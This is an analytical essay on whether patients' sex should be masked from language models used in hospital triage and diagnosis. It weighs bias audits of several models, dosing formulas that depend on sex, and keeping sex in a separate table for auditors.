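The argument for removing sex from records is strongest for triage. If two patients with the same symptoms and vital signs should wait the same time, a model that receives identical records for them has no basis for ranking one above the other. Instructing the model to ignore gender does not guarantee this, and it barely changed DeepSeek's bias in the Boston audit. Retraining on gender-neutral records did not lower agreement with nurses.

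Lee and colleagues consider masking sex and race reasonable in triage because neither should influence a patient's priority. They made twelve versions of each emergency record, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, and tested seven models, some with two kinds of prompt. Sex had a statistically significant effect in four of the eleven combinations of model and prompt, and in all four women got more urgent scores on average. The Bordeaux model and DeepSeek tended to give men more urgent scores. If the direction of the bias varies this much between models, masking sex is more dependable than trying to correct for the bias.

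Lee and colleagues did not test masking, however, and triage depends on sex when a patient might have a pregnancy outside the womb. A field for possible pregnancy would give the model that information directly, but it would often also reveal the patient's sex.

The best reason to keep sex in the records is that diagnosis and treatment can depend on it. Lee and colleagues note that some conditions cause different symptoms in men and women. HL7 gives the example of kidney function, which laboratories may estimate from a blood test using different formulas for men and women. With the widely used 2021 CKD-EPI formula, a creatinine level of 1.0 mg/dL at age 68 gives an estimate of about 61 for a woman and 82 for a man. Doctors use such estimates to set drug doses, so using the wrong formula could make a dose too high or too low.

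A model may also treat a patient as male when the record omits sex. A woman might then receive advice suited to a man, and the record would not show why.

Supporters of removing sex from the records can answer the kidney example, because the laboratory can apply the right formula and give the model only the result. This works for calculations with a known formula, but it is much harder for an open-ended list of possible diagnoses, where nobody can specify in advance every way sex matters.

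The third option is to hide sex from the model but keep it for auditors in a separate table linked by record number. The strongest argument for this option is that removing sex from the whole dataset would hide unequal results. Suppose a model working on neutral records misses more heart attacks in women because their symptoms differ. Auditors can't detect this with swapped pairs. They have to compare the model's errors for real women and real men, so they need to know each patient's sex. Alderman and colleagues recommend including characteristics such as sex in datasets for this reason.

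Keeping a linked table carries a privacy risk. Alderman and colleagues recommend giving only group totals where individual details could identify or endanger someone. But an auditor who knows only that 52% of the patients were men can't calculate a separate error rate for women.

Auditors need the patient's sex whether or not the model receives it, so the third option can be combined with either of the others. The dispute is over whether the model should receive it, and that should depend on the task. A hospital can run each task with and without sex on cases that have an established answer, and report results separately for the cases where clinicians expect sex to matter. If removing sex lowers accuracy only in those cases, the hospital has good reason to include it for them and omit it elsewhere.

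Models do not reliably identify when a patient's sex is relevant, which is a problem for the simpler approach of leaving sex in every record and asking the model to use it only when relevant. Liu, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare*, gave six models 117 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They told each model that it was a female doctor, a male doctor or a doctor of unspecified gender, and asked whether the patient's gender was relevant to the diagnosis.

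The doctor's gender should not have affected the answers, but Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer under all three descriptions of the doctor in only 59% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 81%, and only GPT-4.1 exceeded 90%. Llama answered that the patient's gender was relevant more often in the role of a male doctor than in that of a female one. When Liu and colleagues asked instead whether gender was necessary for the diagnosis, most models were consistent in more than 95% of cases, so consistency depended heavily on the wording of the question.

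Some of this inconsistency may be random. Liu and colleagues ran each prompt three times but don't report how often the answers changed when the doctor's gender stayed the same. They also didn't assess which answers were medically correct. The diagnoses seemed more stable, with consistency above 90% for every model, but this measure counted three different wrong diagnoses as consistent.

All six models are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may be more consistent. Until a hospital has tested this on its own system, clinicians should decide which tasks need the patient's sex, and software should apply their decision the same way to every record.
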